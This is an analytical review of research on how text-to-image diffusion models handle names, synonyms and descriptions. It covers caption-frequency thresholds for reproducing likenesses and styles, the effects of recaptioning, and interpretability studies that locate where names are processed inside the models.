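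This kind of error probably inflates the scores of descriptions more than those of names. A description that fails to produce Batman is still likely to produce a man in a dark cape and mask, whom a judge may well accept as Batman. A name the model does not recognise is less likely to produce anything similar. If so, the advantage of names is larger than the studies with automatic judges report.

Human judges don't entirely solve the problem. Wang and colleagues' judges knew which character each image was supposed to resemble, and they might have accepted a character who was only similar. A stricter test would show people the images without the prompts, mix in some deliberate look-alikes and ask whom each image depicts.

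### What a single word brings up

The opposite case, in which an ordinary word produces a specific character, is easiest to study with one-word prompts. In *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) gave 11 open image models words with several unrelated meanings and generated 50 images per word with each model. For each image, at least three people selected the meanings it showed.

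| Prompt | Share of images showing a proper name's meaning | Share showing other meanings |
|---|---|---|
| stitch | The cartoon character Stitch, 63.6% | Sewing stitch, 18.0% |
| bat | Batman, 38.5% | The animal, 87.3%; baseball bat, 0% |
| bill | A person named Bill, 69.1% | Banknote, 23.3%; bill to pay, 2.5%; bird's bill, 0.4% |
| bug | Volkswagen Beetle, 10.9% | Beetle (the insect), 90.2% |
| jelly | A person named Jelly, 0.2% | Gelatine dessert, 93.8% |

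The most telling example is "Stitch", the name of a blue alien from a Disney film. The name does not describe how he looks, and as an ordinary word it suggests needle and thread, but the models drew the alien more than three times as often as sewing. Presumably many of the captions containing "stitch" accompanied pictures of him, although Kaskov and colleagues did not count them.

A model can show two meanings of a word in the same image. For the prompt "bat", the figures for Batman and the animal add up to well over 100%, so many of the images must have contained both. Models can also blend two meanings into one object. In another example from the paper, the prompt "beetle" produced a Volkswagen Beetle in the form of an insect.

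The results for "bill" are weaker evidence. Viewers cannot tell from a picture that a man is called Bill, so this figure shows only that the models often drew a person. Kaskov and colleagues' conclusion that models have a pronounced bias towards proper names also does not hold for every word, since "bug" mostly gave insects and "jelly" almost always gave dessert.

Extra words can help when a single word is too vague. Kaskov and colleagues had a language model expand each word in their main list into a prompt of one or two sentences, then gave these prompts to PixArt-α. The share of images that showed none of the word's listed meanings fell from 29.7% to 10.7%.

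### What general nouns bring up

Descriptions consist largely of general words, so they can work only if the model draws the right thing for words like "reptile" or "plumber". Baryshnikov and Ryabinin (2023), in *Hypernymy Understanding Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models via WordNet Hierarchy*, tested this using WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by kind, so that a green lizard, for example, is a lizard, which is a reptile. They generated 32 images for each general noun, using prompts such as "An image of a dog", and ran an image classifier on them. Their main score was the probability the classifier assigned to things that fall under the noun.

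The five models' average scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.35, with Stable Diffusion 1.4 at 0.33. These are old models, and the scores probably understate their abilities, because the classifier recognises only 1,000 categories and some of the nouns are as vague as "optical device". The individual failures are more informative. The models did not seem to have learned "phalanger", an Australian marsupial, or "oscine", a kind of songbird. They had learned only one meaning each of "convertible" and "landing".

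These failures show that a correct general term can be as useless as an unknown name. Calling an animal a phalanger would be accurate, but "a small furry animal with a long tail, climbing a tree" would probably give a better picture.

The images also had limited variety. A second score measured how widely a model's images covered the different kinds of thing that a noun includes, and the five models scored between 0.18 and 0.26 out of a possible 1. Lowering the guidance of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 7.5 to 2.5 made its images more varied, but about three times out of four, people thought the images with stronger guidance matched the prompt better. With ordinary settings, a general noun tends to produce a few typical examples. If Mario is one of the typical plumbers in the training data, this could help a general word produce images of him too.

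Baryshnikov and Ryabinin also checked whether models did better on nouns that appeared more often in training captions. The correlation was weak (0.29) for Latent Diffusion, an early model, and close to zero for Stable Diffusion 1.4. These results don't necessarily contradict the idea that captions determine what a word brings up, because the counts combine all of a word's meanings. A count of "convertible" includes every caption that uses the word for a car, so it is a poor guide to whether a model has learned the meaning "sofa bed".

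### Made-up words

Even a word that no caption contains can produce consistent pictures. Fraser (2026), in *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, built 200 nonsense words from English sound clusters, such as "cr-", which appears in "crash" and "crush", and "-oid", which appears in "humanoid". Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated 16 images for each word. A word's consistency score was the share of its images whose closest match, out of 5,664 images from all the words tested, came from the same word. The 200 words averaged 0.37, compared with 0.21 for random pronounceable strings and 0.14 for unpronounceable ones.

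Three of the words had a perfect score and, according to Fraser, no existing meaning that could explain it. "Snudgeoid" produced robots, "crashax" off-road vehicles and "broomix" a character in the style of the Asterix comics. Fraser attributes this to the sounds of the words, but two of them contain ordinary English words, "crash" and "broom". Fraser disqualified "crashor" and "groomus" for that reason, so only "snudgeoid" passes the same test.

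A simpler explanation is that some of the tokens in these words have their own associations. The same may be true of misspelled names, whose tokens could be associated with something unrelated to the name.

### A celebrity's likeness from listed features

Fraser also makes the strongest claim for descriptions, which is that a prompt can produce a celebrity's likeness without the name if it lists enough of the person's features. In this view, the model stores the likeness where many features overlap as well as under the name. This is plausible because the combination of features can be nearly unique, even if thousands of people share each one.

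Fraser's test was small, with one celebrity, Marilyn Monroe, and one model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. Fraser prompted the model with features of her face, hair and make-up and the style of her era. In the first round, 9 of 111 images (8%) came close to her likeness. Allowing for the margin of error, the true rate was roughly 4% to 15%. The prompts in the early rounds also kept producing a different woman, who had some of the listed features but was clearly not Monroe, which shows that even a fairly detailed list can repeatedly produce the wrong face.

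The success rate rose to about 60% and then 70% in later rounds, before falling to 53%. But by then Fraser was selecting the images that looked most like Monroe and training an addition to the model on them. That selection relied on a person who already knew what she looked like, so the later results do not show how well the features work by themselves.

Face-recognition software compared the generated faces only with one another, not with photographs of Monroe, so it could show that the faces were consistent but not that they were hers. The examples made from her name came from a different system, Grok, so there is no count of how often Stable Diffusion 1.5 would have produced her from the name under the same conditions.

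Monroe is also an unusually favourable choice, because photographers and artists have repeated the same few features of her appearance for decades. Fraser expects only approximate matches for people who have been photographed less thoroughly. The 8% from the first round is therefore some evidence that a list of features can produce a famous face, but not that it will do so reliably or work for someone whose most visible features are ordinary.

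## How training captions determine which names work

Studies by Hoag and colleagues and by He and colleagues tested mostly well-known subjects, so their results cannot show how many training captions must contain a name before it works. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025) estimated this number, which it calls the imitation threshold, for people and artists' styles in four early image models. It found that a name generally starts to produce a recognisable likeness once the training data contains 200 to 700 pictures of the person or in the artist's style with the name in the caption.

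The threshold is probably less sharp than the term suggests. How well a name works depends on the number of captions, but also on how clearly the pictures show the person and whether it is the name people normally use. Developers who replace web captions with new ones may weaken some names and attach others to the wrong pictures.

### Estimating the imitation threshold

Verma and colleagues estimated the threshold in five steps:

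1. They chose 400 celebrities, 400 politicians, 400 classical artists and 400 modern artists. Some had no pictures in the training data and others had tens or hundreds of thousands.
2. They searched the LAION captions for each name and downloaded up to 100,000 of the matching images. They compared these with up to ten reference pictures of the person or the artist's work, and counted only the images that matched. For names with more than 100,000 captions, they scaled up the result.
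3. They generated 1,000 images of each concept, 200 from each of five prompts such as "A photorealistic close-up photograph of X" or "A painting in the style of X".
4. They scored the likeness with software that turns a face or an art style into an embedding. The score is the average cosine similarity between the generated images and the ten training images most like them.
5. They put the concepts in order from the fewest training images to the most, and used an algorithm called PELT to find where the average score changed. They took the first such change as the threshold.

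| Model | Captioned images in the training data | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Diffusion | 400 million | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 2.3 billion | 399 | 284 | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.3 billion | 371 | 302 | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5.85 billion | 617 | 385 | 330 | 292 |

These numbers are rough. To see how much they depended on the choice of concepts, Verma and colleagues repeated the calculation 1,000 times with random subsets of each group. For celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.1, they give the result as 399 ± 85 in one place and 399 ± 3 in another. The margin of 3 appears to be 85 divided by the square root of 1,000. It would shrink further with more repetitions, so 85 is the better guide to the uncertainty. The estimates also changed between versions of the study, with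 the threshold for classical artists in Stable Diffusion 1.1 rising from 112 images to 304.

The choice of scoring software matters too. In early experiments, Verma and colleagues used a face-recognition model that was poor at telling apart people in some demographic groups, which distorted the scores. They replaced it and checked the new scores against human ratings. Fifteen people rated generated images of 40 celebrities, 20 above the threshold and 20 below. The threshold classification matched their judgement of the likeness 82.5% of the time, and it matched an art expert's ratings of 20 styles 95% of the time.

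The threshold therefore predicts fairly well whether a name will work, but it describes a whole group, such as politicians. It doesn't give the number of pictures a model needs for any particular politician.

### Names without pictures and pictures without names

A caption may name someone who isn't in the picture. Some captions that mention Mary Lee Pfeiffer, Tom Cruise's mother, accompany pictures that don't show her. Verma and colleagues found that, on average, only about 60% of the images whose captions mentioned a person or an artist's style contained that person or style. At that rate, a name that appears in 500 captions would have only about 300 pictures of the person.

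The opposite mismatch, a picture of someone the caption doesn't name, may be much more common. Verma and colleagues assumed that they could ignore such pictures. To check, they ran face recognition on 100,000 random LAION images and looked for ten very famous people. They report that they would have missed at most 0.051% of images per person, but this is a share of all 100,000 images. The share of each person's own pictures is more relevant. The software found Abraham Lincoln in 52 images, and only one caption named him. For all ten people together, it found 120 faces, and only six captions included the right name.

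Some of those 120 faces may be look-alikes, because the software searched about 57,000 images with faces and even a low error rate would produce some false matches. But if the pattern is real, most pictures of very famous people have captions that don't name them. A model can't use these pictures to connect the face with the name, though it could connect the face with other words in the captions, such as "president" in Lincoln's case. This may be one way a description or keyword produces a person the prompt doesn't name.

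It also limits a use that Verma and colleagues propose for the threshold. They suggest that a model can't reproduce a concept that is too rare in its training data, which could matter in disputes over copyright and privacy. But their method counts only pictures with the name in the caption. A low count may mean that the name won't work, but it doesn't show that the model can't draw the face from another prompt.

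Counting one spelling of a name can also leave out relevant pictures. The actor Thandiwe Newton had only 172 pictures under that name, well below the threshold, but Stable Diffusion 1.1 drew her with a score of 0.26, while celebrities with similar counts scored 0.01 and 0.04. This is because another 12,177 pictures had captions with the spelling "Thandie Newton", and the text encoder gives the two spellings nearly identical embeddings (cosine similarity 0.96). So a spelling that is rare in captions can work if its embedding is close enough to that of a common spelling. Most of the randomly misspelled names tested by He and colleagues failed, probably because few of them had embeddings this close to the original's.

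Cacee Cobb, another celebrity, is an exception in the other direction. Her generated likeness was poor even though she had 706 pictures, and she was alone in only six of them. If a caption names one person and the picture shows five, nothing directly indicates which face belongs to the name. Verma and colleagues found that group pictures could explain about 20% of the cases where someone had many pictures but a poor likeness. They found no common cause for the rest.

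Group pictures may also explain why politicians had lower thresholds than celebrities. Among people with fewer than 1,000 pictures, politicians had about twice as many pictures of themselves alone as celebrities did.

### Whether more captioned pictures cause a better likeness

The estimates come from comparing different people, and people with more pictures may differ in other ways. A film star with 10,000 pictures may also have clearer portraits than a local politician with 100. The ideal experiment would train the same model repeatedly with different numbers of pictures of the same person. Verma and colleagues estimate that even an efficient version could cost $10 million, so they relied on three assumptions and tested each more cheaply.

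They assumed that two people with the same number of pictures would get about the same score. To test this, they took pairs of concepts whose counts differed by fewer than ten and averaged the differences in their scores. The averages were close to zero, from −0.0088 for classical artists to 0.0023 for politicians. But positive and negative differences cancel out, so an average could be near zero even if the scores in many pairs were far apart. Many pairs also consist of people with hardly any pictures, who nearly all score close to zero. Thandiwe Newton's score shows that two people with similar counts can have scores that differ by more than 0.2, at least when the count misses an alias.

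They also assumed that nothing else explained the link between the number of pictures and the likeness. To test this, they chose ten politicians, including Javier Milei, who became prominent after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then trained that model further on 50 to 800 pictures of a politician, mixed with 10,000 random images from LAION.

| Pictures of the politician | Average likeness score |
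|---|---|
| 50 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.16 |
| 200 | 0.21 |
| 250 | 0.26 |
| 500 | 0.31 |
| 800 | 0.34 |

This is the study's best evidence that more captioned pictures cause a better likeness, because Verma and colleagues themselves varied the number of pictures. The scores rose fastest between 50 and 100 pictures and gradually after that, with no sudden jump at any point.

Verma and colleagues put the threshold in this experiment at 250 pictures because the score there reached 0.26, the average for politicians above the original threshold. This is close to their original estimate of 234 for the same model. But requiring a score of 0.21 would have put the threshold at 200 pictures, and requiring 0.31 would have put it at 500.

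Pictures of the politician were also far more concentrated in the further training than 250 pictures would be in the original training. They made up about one training image in 40, compared with about one in nine million in a dataset of 2.3 billion images. The close agreement between 250 and 234 may therefore be partly a coincidence.

The third assumption was that every picture of a concept contributes equally. Verma and colleagues drew 20 random samples of 400 pictures for each of five politicians and trained a model on each sample. The scores hardly varied between samples, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.03 around averages of 0.30 to 0.38. But random samples this large would all contain a similar mixture of good and bad pictures, so the test can't show that a crowded group photograph contributes as much as a portrait. The case of Cacee Cobb suggests that it contributes less.

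The number of captioned pictures affects whether a name works, and a few hundred is a reasonable estimate of how many these models need. The evidence for a sharp threshold is much weaker. The four models are also old, and Verma and colleagues don't claim that their numbers apply to larger models or other training data.

### Why the commonest synonym works best

Many concepts have several names, and a model may know one of them much better than the others. In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024), Parashar, Lin and colleagues studied this for animals, plants and everyday objects. They asked ChatGPT for common names for each concept, such as "Panthera tigris" for "tiger", and searched the LAION captions for all of them. They then used another language model, Llama 2, to remove captions that used the word for something else, such as "tiger shark" or "Tiger Woods". They adjusted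 the definitions they gave Llama 2 until more than 85% of the captions it kept referred to the right concept in a small test.

The counts were extremely uneven, and models from the CLIP family recognised common concepts much more accurately than rare ones. CLIP correctly identifies 60% to 80% of images on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, but less than 10% of the images in each of more than ten categories. One of these is the night snake, which DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL also failed to draw.

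This is only a correlation. A night snake may be difficult partly because it looks like many other snakes, not just because few captions mention it.

Many names remain rare even when captions are collected by searching for them. Parashar and colleagues examined the statistics for MetaCLIP, a model similar to CLIP whose developers built its dataset from 500,000 search phrases, with up to 20,000 images per phrase. More than half of the phrases had fewer than 50 images. By Verma and colleagues' thresholds, most of those phrases would be far too rare to work as names in an image model, but the thresholds come from different models and concern faces and art styles, so they may not apply here.

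Parashar and colleagues then changed only the name in the prompt, replacing each category's original name with its most frequent synonym in the captions. For example, "cash machine" became "ATM", which is about ten times as common in LAION. They compared this with CuPL, a method that adds visual descriptions written by a language model. All the results below are for recognising images, not generating them.

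| Test | Original name | Original name with descriptions (CuPL) | Commonest synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.9% | 63.7% | 63.6% |
| Flowers | 68.0% | 65.8% | 76.6% |
| Cars | 79.2% | 80.0% | 82.7% |
| Aircraft | 16.7% | 17.8% | 18.0% |
| Pets | 86.7% | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Food | 80.9% | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| Textures | 54.5% | 59.1% | 59.9% |

Using a better name gave higher accuracy than adding descriptions in every test except ImageNet, where the two were almost equal. The difference was largest for flowers, where adding descriptions reduced accuracy. Adding them to the better flower names also lowered accuracy, from 76.6% to 72.3%.

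Because the model and the test images stayed the same, the wording must have caused these differences. Frequency is a less certain explanation, since a common synonym may have other advantages, such as being less ambiguous.

A name must be distinctive as well as frequent. ChatGPT suggested "big cat" as a synonym for "tiger", but Parashar and colleagues discarded it because a model could confuse it with "tabby cat", another ImageNet category. They kept a synonym only if its embedding was closer to the right category than to any other, and found this filtering crucial. This fits the probability argument, in which a useful word must be common in captions of the concept and rare in captions of similar concepts.

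### Synonyms and species names in generated pictures

Parashar and colleagues also give examples in which replacing a name with a synonym corrects the generated image. Thorn apple is a plant with large, trumpet-shaped flowers. When the prompt used that name, Stable Diffusion XL drew an apple with thorns, and DALL·E 3 added thorns to the flower. When the prompt used "datura", another name for the plant, both drew it correctly, so neither model lacked the concept.

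But "thorn apple" is the rarer name, and it consists of two ordinary words that suggest the wrong picture. The example can't show which disadvantage matters more.

The bank swallow, a small brown and white bird, is a slightly better test of frequency. Both models gave the bird the wrong colours when prompted with "bank swallow" and the right ones when prompted with "sand martin", which is more common in the captions. Both names contain an ordinary word that doesn't describe the bird's appearance, but "swallow" may have made the pictures look more like other, more colourful swallows. These are also a few selected examples, and Parashar and colleagues did not measure how often changing the name helps an image model.

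Scientific names should help test whether it matters more for a name to be common or to refer to only one thing. "Panthera tigris" refers only to the tiger, while captions also use "tiger" for sharks and golfers, but far fewer captions use the Latin name. Parashar and colleagues cite an earlier study by some of the same researchers, which found that models recognise species better from common English names than from Latin ones. This suggests that an exclusive name is of little use if the model has rarely seen it.

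That finding concerns recognition, and drawing a species correctly may be harder than choosing its name from a list. An English name also isn't always better. "Datura" is the scientific name of a genus, but it was the more frequent name in the captions and the one that worked. Gardeners use the Latin names of many plants in everyday speech, so for those plants the Latin name may well be the better choice.

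### How recaptioning helps descriptions

So far this section has discussed captions that people wrote for the web. Replacing those captions changes which words a model can learn. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (Segalis, Valevski and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest evidence that descriptive captions make a model follow descriptions better.

"A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words" (Segalis et al., 2023) used 10 million photographs from LAION. The researchers asked people to describe 100 of them, once in a short sentence and once in one or two detailed ones. They used these examples to adapt PaLI, a captioning model from Google, and had it write new captions for all 10 million. Then they trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 further on the photographs with the new captions and, as a control, trained a second copy on the same photographs with their original alt text.

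| Measure | Original model | Trained further on alt text | Trained further on new captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images that followed prompts for everyday scenes, judged by people | 29.3% | 33.4% | 48.1% |
| Images that followed more difficult prompts, judged by people | 15.6% | 13.2% | 22.1% |
| Automatic score for drawing the requested objects | 78.9 | 79.0 | 84.3 |
| Automatic score for putting objects in the right place | 57.6 | 57.4 | 62.4 |

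Since the photographs were the same, the better results must come from the captions. This is stronger evidence of cause than comparing two released models, which usually differ in many other ways.

Segalis and colleagues attribute the improvement to the new captions being more like the prompts people type and containing more information about each picture. On a scale of 1 to 5, human raters gave the original captions an average of 2.9 for accuracy and completeness, compared with 3.6 for the short new captions and 4.3 for the long ones. A model can learn what "a red bench and a yellow clock" means only if its training captions regularly mention such details.

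### How recaptioning may remove names

However, a new caption may leave out the name. In one of Segalis and colleagues' examples, the alt text identifies a motorcycle as a "2013 ducati monster 1100 evo diesel", followed by irrelevant words about bedroom furniture. The long new caption describes a modern motorcycle in black, grey and green on a black background. It is cleaner and more complete, but a model can't learn from it what a Ducati Monster is. The short new caption is "A green benelli motorcycle", which names a different manufacturer.

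One example can't show how often this happens, but a calculation shows why it could matter. Suppose 400 pictures of a politician have the name in their captions. That is above the threshold of 302 that Verma and colleagues estimated for politicians in Stable Diffusion 1.5. If developers replaced half of the captions with ones that left out the name, 200 named pictures would remain, which is below the threshold. If they replaced 95%, only 20 would remain, while a film star with 50,000 named pictures would still have 2,500.

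Recaptioning should therefore do the most harm to names that were barely common enough to work. Captioning models are also more likely to recognise famous subjects and name them, which would further widen the gap between famous and obscure names.

The remedies developers have tried should differ in how well they protect rare names. Keeping half of the original captions, as Esser and colleagues did, protects common names better than rare ones. Telling the captioning model to use names, as Lens's developers did, helps only with subjects it recognises. Giving it the web page's text, as Nucleus-Image's developers did, should also help with obscure subjects if the text is correct.

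Whether recaptioning weakens names remains uncertain. Segalis and colleagues trained one model on alt text and another on new captions, but they measured how well the models followed descriptions of scenes, not whether they drew named people or products correctly. Both models started from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which had already learned many names from alt text. A test of names would therefore have shown whether the new captions made the model forget them, but not whether a model trained only on such captions would have learned them.

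### When a caption names the wrong artist

A captioning model can also add a name that doesn't belong. Meyer, Padgett and colleagues (2024) describe this risk in *Public Domain 12M*, which presents a dataset of 12.4 million copyright-free images with captions written by the model Florence-2. If an old painting resembles a living artist's work, the captioning model might name that artist in the caption. Meyer and colleagues call this "style leakage".

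An image model trained on such captions could learn to produce a consistent style from the living artist's name even if its training data included none of the artist's work. The style would come from other people's pictures. Someone who used the name in a prompt might wrongly conclude that the developers had trained the model on the artist's work without permission.

A convincing imitation can still be useful evidence. If the pictures share features found only in the artist's own work, style leakage is a poor explanation. If their style is consistent but merely looks similar to the artist's, one would have to check which training pictures had the artist's name in their captions and who made them. Captions written by people can cause the same problem, for example when a seller compares an unknown painter to a famous one.

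Meyer and colleagues did not measure how often Florence-2 made this mistake. They reduced the risk by checking the captions against a list of artists from the image-model company Midjourney and removing any mention of those still alive after 1954. This method can catch only artists on the list, so less well-known artists could still have their names attached to someone else's work.

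## Where names are processed inside the model

A model trained on enough captioned pictures can connect a name with a face, and the evidence suggests that this connection lies in both the text encoder and the image network (the part of the model that estimates the noise at each step). The text encoder combines the pieces of a name into an embedding that the image network can use, while much of the information about how the face or style looks seems to be in the image network. Researchers have found little sign that text encoders convert a description into the matching name, although the most direct test has serious problems.

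### Tracing a name through Stable Diffusion

Causal tracing looks for the parts of a network that carry a particular piece of information. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted it from research on language models. For a prompt such as "airplane in the style of Van Gogh", it works as follows:

1. Generate an image normally and save the output of every layer.
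2. Add random noise to the vectors for "Van Gogh" before they enter the text encoder. The new image no longer has his style.
3. Run the damaged prompt again, but replace the output of one layer with the saved version.
4. Repeat this for each layer and see which replacements bring the style back.

Basu and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1,344 prompts about objects, styles, colours and actions. They measured success with CLIPScore, which estimates how well an image matches a caption, and set the passing score using people's judgements of a few images.

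The model's CLIP text encoder has 12 blocks. Each contains a self-attention layer, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. The only replacement that worked was in the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject (the end of "Gogh" in "Van Gogh"). The larger CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1 gave the same result.

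This location makes sense because, in CLIP, only the last token of a name can reflect the whole name, and the first self-attention layer is the earliest place it can do so.

A second experiment supports the finding. Basu and colleagues changed the weights of that one layer so that it treated "Van Gogh" like "painting", and Van Gogh's style disappeared from the images. The same kind of change in the self-attention layers of the other 11 blocks had little effect.

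But neither experiment shows that the layer stores what a Van Gogh looks like. Everything after the first layer depends on its output, so restoring that output might just let the rest of the model run as usual. Basu and colleagues found that after the edit, a prompt that shared no words with the artist's name could still produce his style. The edit had broken the link from the name, but the image network could still draw the style.

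The layer isn't specific to names. It was the only effective place for all four kinds of prompt, including ones like "a blue car". Only the style prompts contained people's names, and no prompt contained a long description of a person or character. A description would presumably pass through the same layer, but its information would be spread over many words, so no single token would carry all of it.

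In the image network, by contrast, restoring any one of many layers could bring the missing content back, and which layers worked depended on the type of content. For example, the first self-attention layer mattered for style but not for objects, colours or actions. In some cases, restoring a single layer brought an object back even when noise had replaced the whole prompt in the later cross-attention layers. By that point, the image network's own signals contained enough information to draw the object without the text.

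### No single location in newer models

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) concluded that the single location in the text encoder exists only when a model uses one CLIP encoder by itself. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, they repeated the tracing on Stable Diffusion XL, which has two CLIP encoders, and on DeepFloyd IF, which has a T5 encoder. They found no single layer and token that could restore the content in either model.

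The reasons may differ between the two models. In Stable Diffusion XL, restoring one encoder may not be enough while the other still produces a damaged embedding. In DeepFloyd, which uses T5 as its text encoder, each token can take in information from the tokens after it as well as before it, so information about a name can spread to the rest of the prompt. Basu and colleagues say this is why editing only the last token of a name failed in DeepFloyd.

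When researchers traced the image networks, only about 5% of the layers in Stable Diffusion XL could restore the content, far fewer than in the earlier versions. No layer in DeepFloyd had a strong effect.

In the 2024 study, Basu and colleagues therefore gave a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a different prompt and left the rest of the network alone, rather than damaging the whole prompt and repairing one layer. For instance, most layers might receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh" while two received "a painting". If the style disappeared from the image, those two layers controlled it.

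In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two neighbouring layers controlled style and another two controlled objects, including the cartoon dog Snoopy, whom the researchers replaced with an ordinary dog. In Stable Diffusion XL, three to five of the 70 cross-attention layers were enough to control these features. Five people compared images made with and without the change and confirmed its effect in about 93% of their judgements.

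This result can be consistent with the 2023 study, which found that cross-attention layers were mostly unimportant, because the two methods test different things. Tracing tests whether one intact layer can restore the content when the prompt is damaged, while the later method tests whether changing a few layers can remove it. A few layers could be necessary for drawing Snoopy even if no single one is sufficient.

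Both studies also used prompts that identify a person by role instead of name. In the 2023 study by Basu and colleagues, Stable Diffusion drew Donald Trump for "President of the United States", Queen Elizabeth for "British Monarch" and Jair Bolsonaro for "President of Brazil". But it drew a mixture of American politicians for "Vice President of the United States" and an unidentified cricketer for "England Test Cricket Captain". A role seems to work like a name if it appears in training captions mostly with one person's face, though neither study counted the captions.

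In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the same two layers controlled these roles and objects such as Snoopy. This suggests that the image network has no separate place for names, at least in that model. In DeepFloyd, the location changed from prompt to prompt, even between the American president and the British monarch.

These layer positions can't be applied directly to Stable Diffusion 3, which uses joint attention instead of cross-attention. It is an open question whether names and descriptions take different routes through such a network.

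### Drawing an image from each layer of the text encoder

Causal tracing finds where information about a name passes through the model, but not how far the encoder has processed it at each stage. The Diffusion Lens, developed by Toker and colleagues, shows this by generating images from the encoder's intermediate layers. It takes the vectors from one of these layers, applies the normalisation step that usually follows the last layer, and gives the result to the image network in place of the finished embedding.

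They tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a CLIP encoder, and DeepFloyd, generating images from every fourth layer. People and GPT-4V then answered questions about what the images showed. The main results include only prompts that worked at the final layer:

| What the prompt asked for | Where it appeared in DeepFloyd's T5 encoder |
|---|---|
| One everyday object | Layers 4 to 16 |
| One object in a given colour | Layers 16 to 20 |
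| Two objects, each in a given colour | Layers 20 to 24 |
| A familiar animal, such as a kangaroo | As early as layer 8 |
| An unfamiliar animal, such as a dik-dik (a small antelope) | Mostly the top layers |
| A celebrity's face | Only the final layers |

Toker and colleagues classified an animal as familiar if its Wikipedia page had at least 1,500 views a day and as unfamiliar if it had fewer than 800. This measure is rough, since it classified the well-known ladybug as unfamiliar. But the familiar animals' names were also significantly more common in LAION captions, so the result suggests that the encoder needs more layers to process a rarer name.

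For the 30 celebrities, the early layers produced a person, later ones added the right gender, hair and clothing, and the final layers added the recognisable face. A face may need the final layers because recognising it depends on finer details than recognising an animal does. A rough outline is enough to tell a kangaroo from a dik-dik, but two actors may differ only in the shape of their features.

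With T5, an unfamiliar animal often appeared first as a generic animal, then as a mammal or a bird, and only then as the right species. With CLIP, the first meaningful image usually already resembled the right species, and later layers refined it. Toker and colleagues suggest that the difference could come from the encoders' training objectives, data or architecture. CLIP was trained to match captions with pictures, which rewards separating species that look different, but the experiment can't show whether this caused the difference.

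These results are compatible with the causal tracing of Stable Diffusion 2.1, which pointed to the first layer, even though the celebrities' faces appeared only at the end. The first layer may combine the parts of a name into a signal, and later layers may then need many steps to turn that signal into a usable embedding.

The Diffusion Lens may also miss information about a face. The image network learned to use only finished embeddings, so an intermediate layer could contain that information in a form the network can't use. All the layer numbers in the table therefore show when the information becomes usable, which may be later than when it first appears.

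### Why names and descriptions may fail differently

Toker and colleagues also studied prompts that failed at the final layer. Among simple prompts that combined an object with a colour or placed one object in or on another, about 80% of those that failed had produced a correct image at an earlier layer. Failed prompts for celebrities and unfamiliar animals had almost never done so.

This suggests that descriptions often fail because the model combines the parts wrongly, while names fail because the model never learned the concept. To draw Mario from a description such as "a man with a moustache, a red cap and blue overalls", the model has to put each colour on the right piece of clothing. Prompts with two coloured objects, which pose a similar problem, had the highest failure rate in the study. If the prompt says "Mario" instead, the model has nothing left to combine once the encoder has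 processed the name.

An ordinary phrase can also interfere when it names something else. For the prompt "a black bird and a green bear", the image from every layer showed a black bear. Toker and colleagues suggest this happens because "black bear" is a common phrase in the training data. The same could happen in a description of a character if two of its words together name something more familiar.

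When a name fails to produce the right person, the method doesn't show which component caused the failure. The encoder may not have distinguished the celebrity from other people, or it may have produced a distinctive embedding that the image network never learned to connect with a face. In either case, the image would show the wrong person at every layer.

### Matching descriptions with names

If an encoder places a description close to the matching name, the description should produce the same picture as the name. Ozaki and colleagues tested whether encoders do this, using 2,764 landmarks and 2,245 paintings. They had GPT-5 rewrite the introduction of each one's Wikipedia article without the name, then matched the rewritten descriptions to the landmarks and paintings by embedding similarity.

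Their paper contradicts itself about the direction of the test. The main text describes using the encoder to find the right name for a description, but a figure caption describes using it to find the right description for a name. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, but the rankings can differ because the description closest to a name may itself be closer to another name.

| Encoder | Landmarks: first guess correct | Landmarks: correct answer in top 100 | Paintings: first guess correct | Paintings: correct answer in top 100 |
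|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing within each category | 0.04% | 3.6% | 0.04% | 4.5% |
| CLIP in Dreamlike 2.0 | 0.0% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 4.5% |
| CLIP in FLUX | 0.0% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 4.5% |
| Smaller CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 19.0% | 76.5% | 6.0% | 36.9% |
| Larger CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.7% | 11.1% | 0.2% | 8.4% |
| T5 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1.2% | 16.7% | 0.3% | 10.4% |
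| T5 in PixArt-α | 0.4% | 6.8% | 1.1% | 9.5% |
| T5 in FLUX | 0.5% | 6.6% | 1.1% | 10.0% |
| Qwen in Qwen-Image | 0.9% | 13.0% | 0.4% | 10.3% |
| RoBERTa | 2.9% | 23.8% | 2.5% | 17.8% |
| SimCSE | 30.6% | 80.9% | 18.1% | 57.9% |

RoBERTa is a language model trained to fill in blanks, and SimCSE is a version of such a model trained further to give sentences with similar meanings similar embeddings. Neither is part of any of these image models. SimCSE did best, but the smaller CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 3.5 easily beat RoBERTa.

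Ozaki and colleagues conclude that the encoders in image models have limited knowledge of landmarks and paintings, but the scores are weak evidence for this. The CLIP encoders in Dreamlike and FLUX scored exactly the same as random guessing. This is suspicious because even an encoder that had never seen a landmark's name should sometimes match "forest" with Białowieża Forest. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 both use the smaller version of CLIP, yet what appears to be the same encoder scored 0% in one model and 19% in the other.

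A likely explanation is that the test took the wrong vector from some of the encoders. CLIP, for example, puts a marker before the first word. Each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the marker's vector is the same for every text. Comparing those vectors would give the same results as random guessing.

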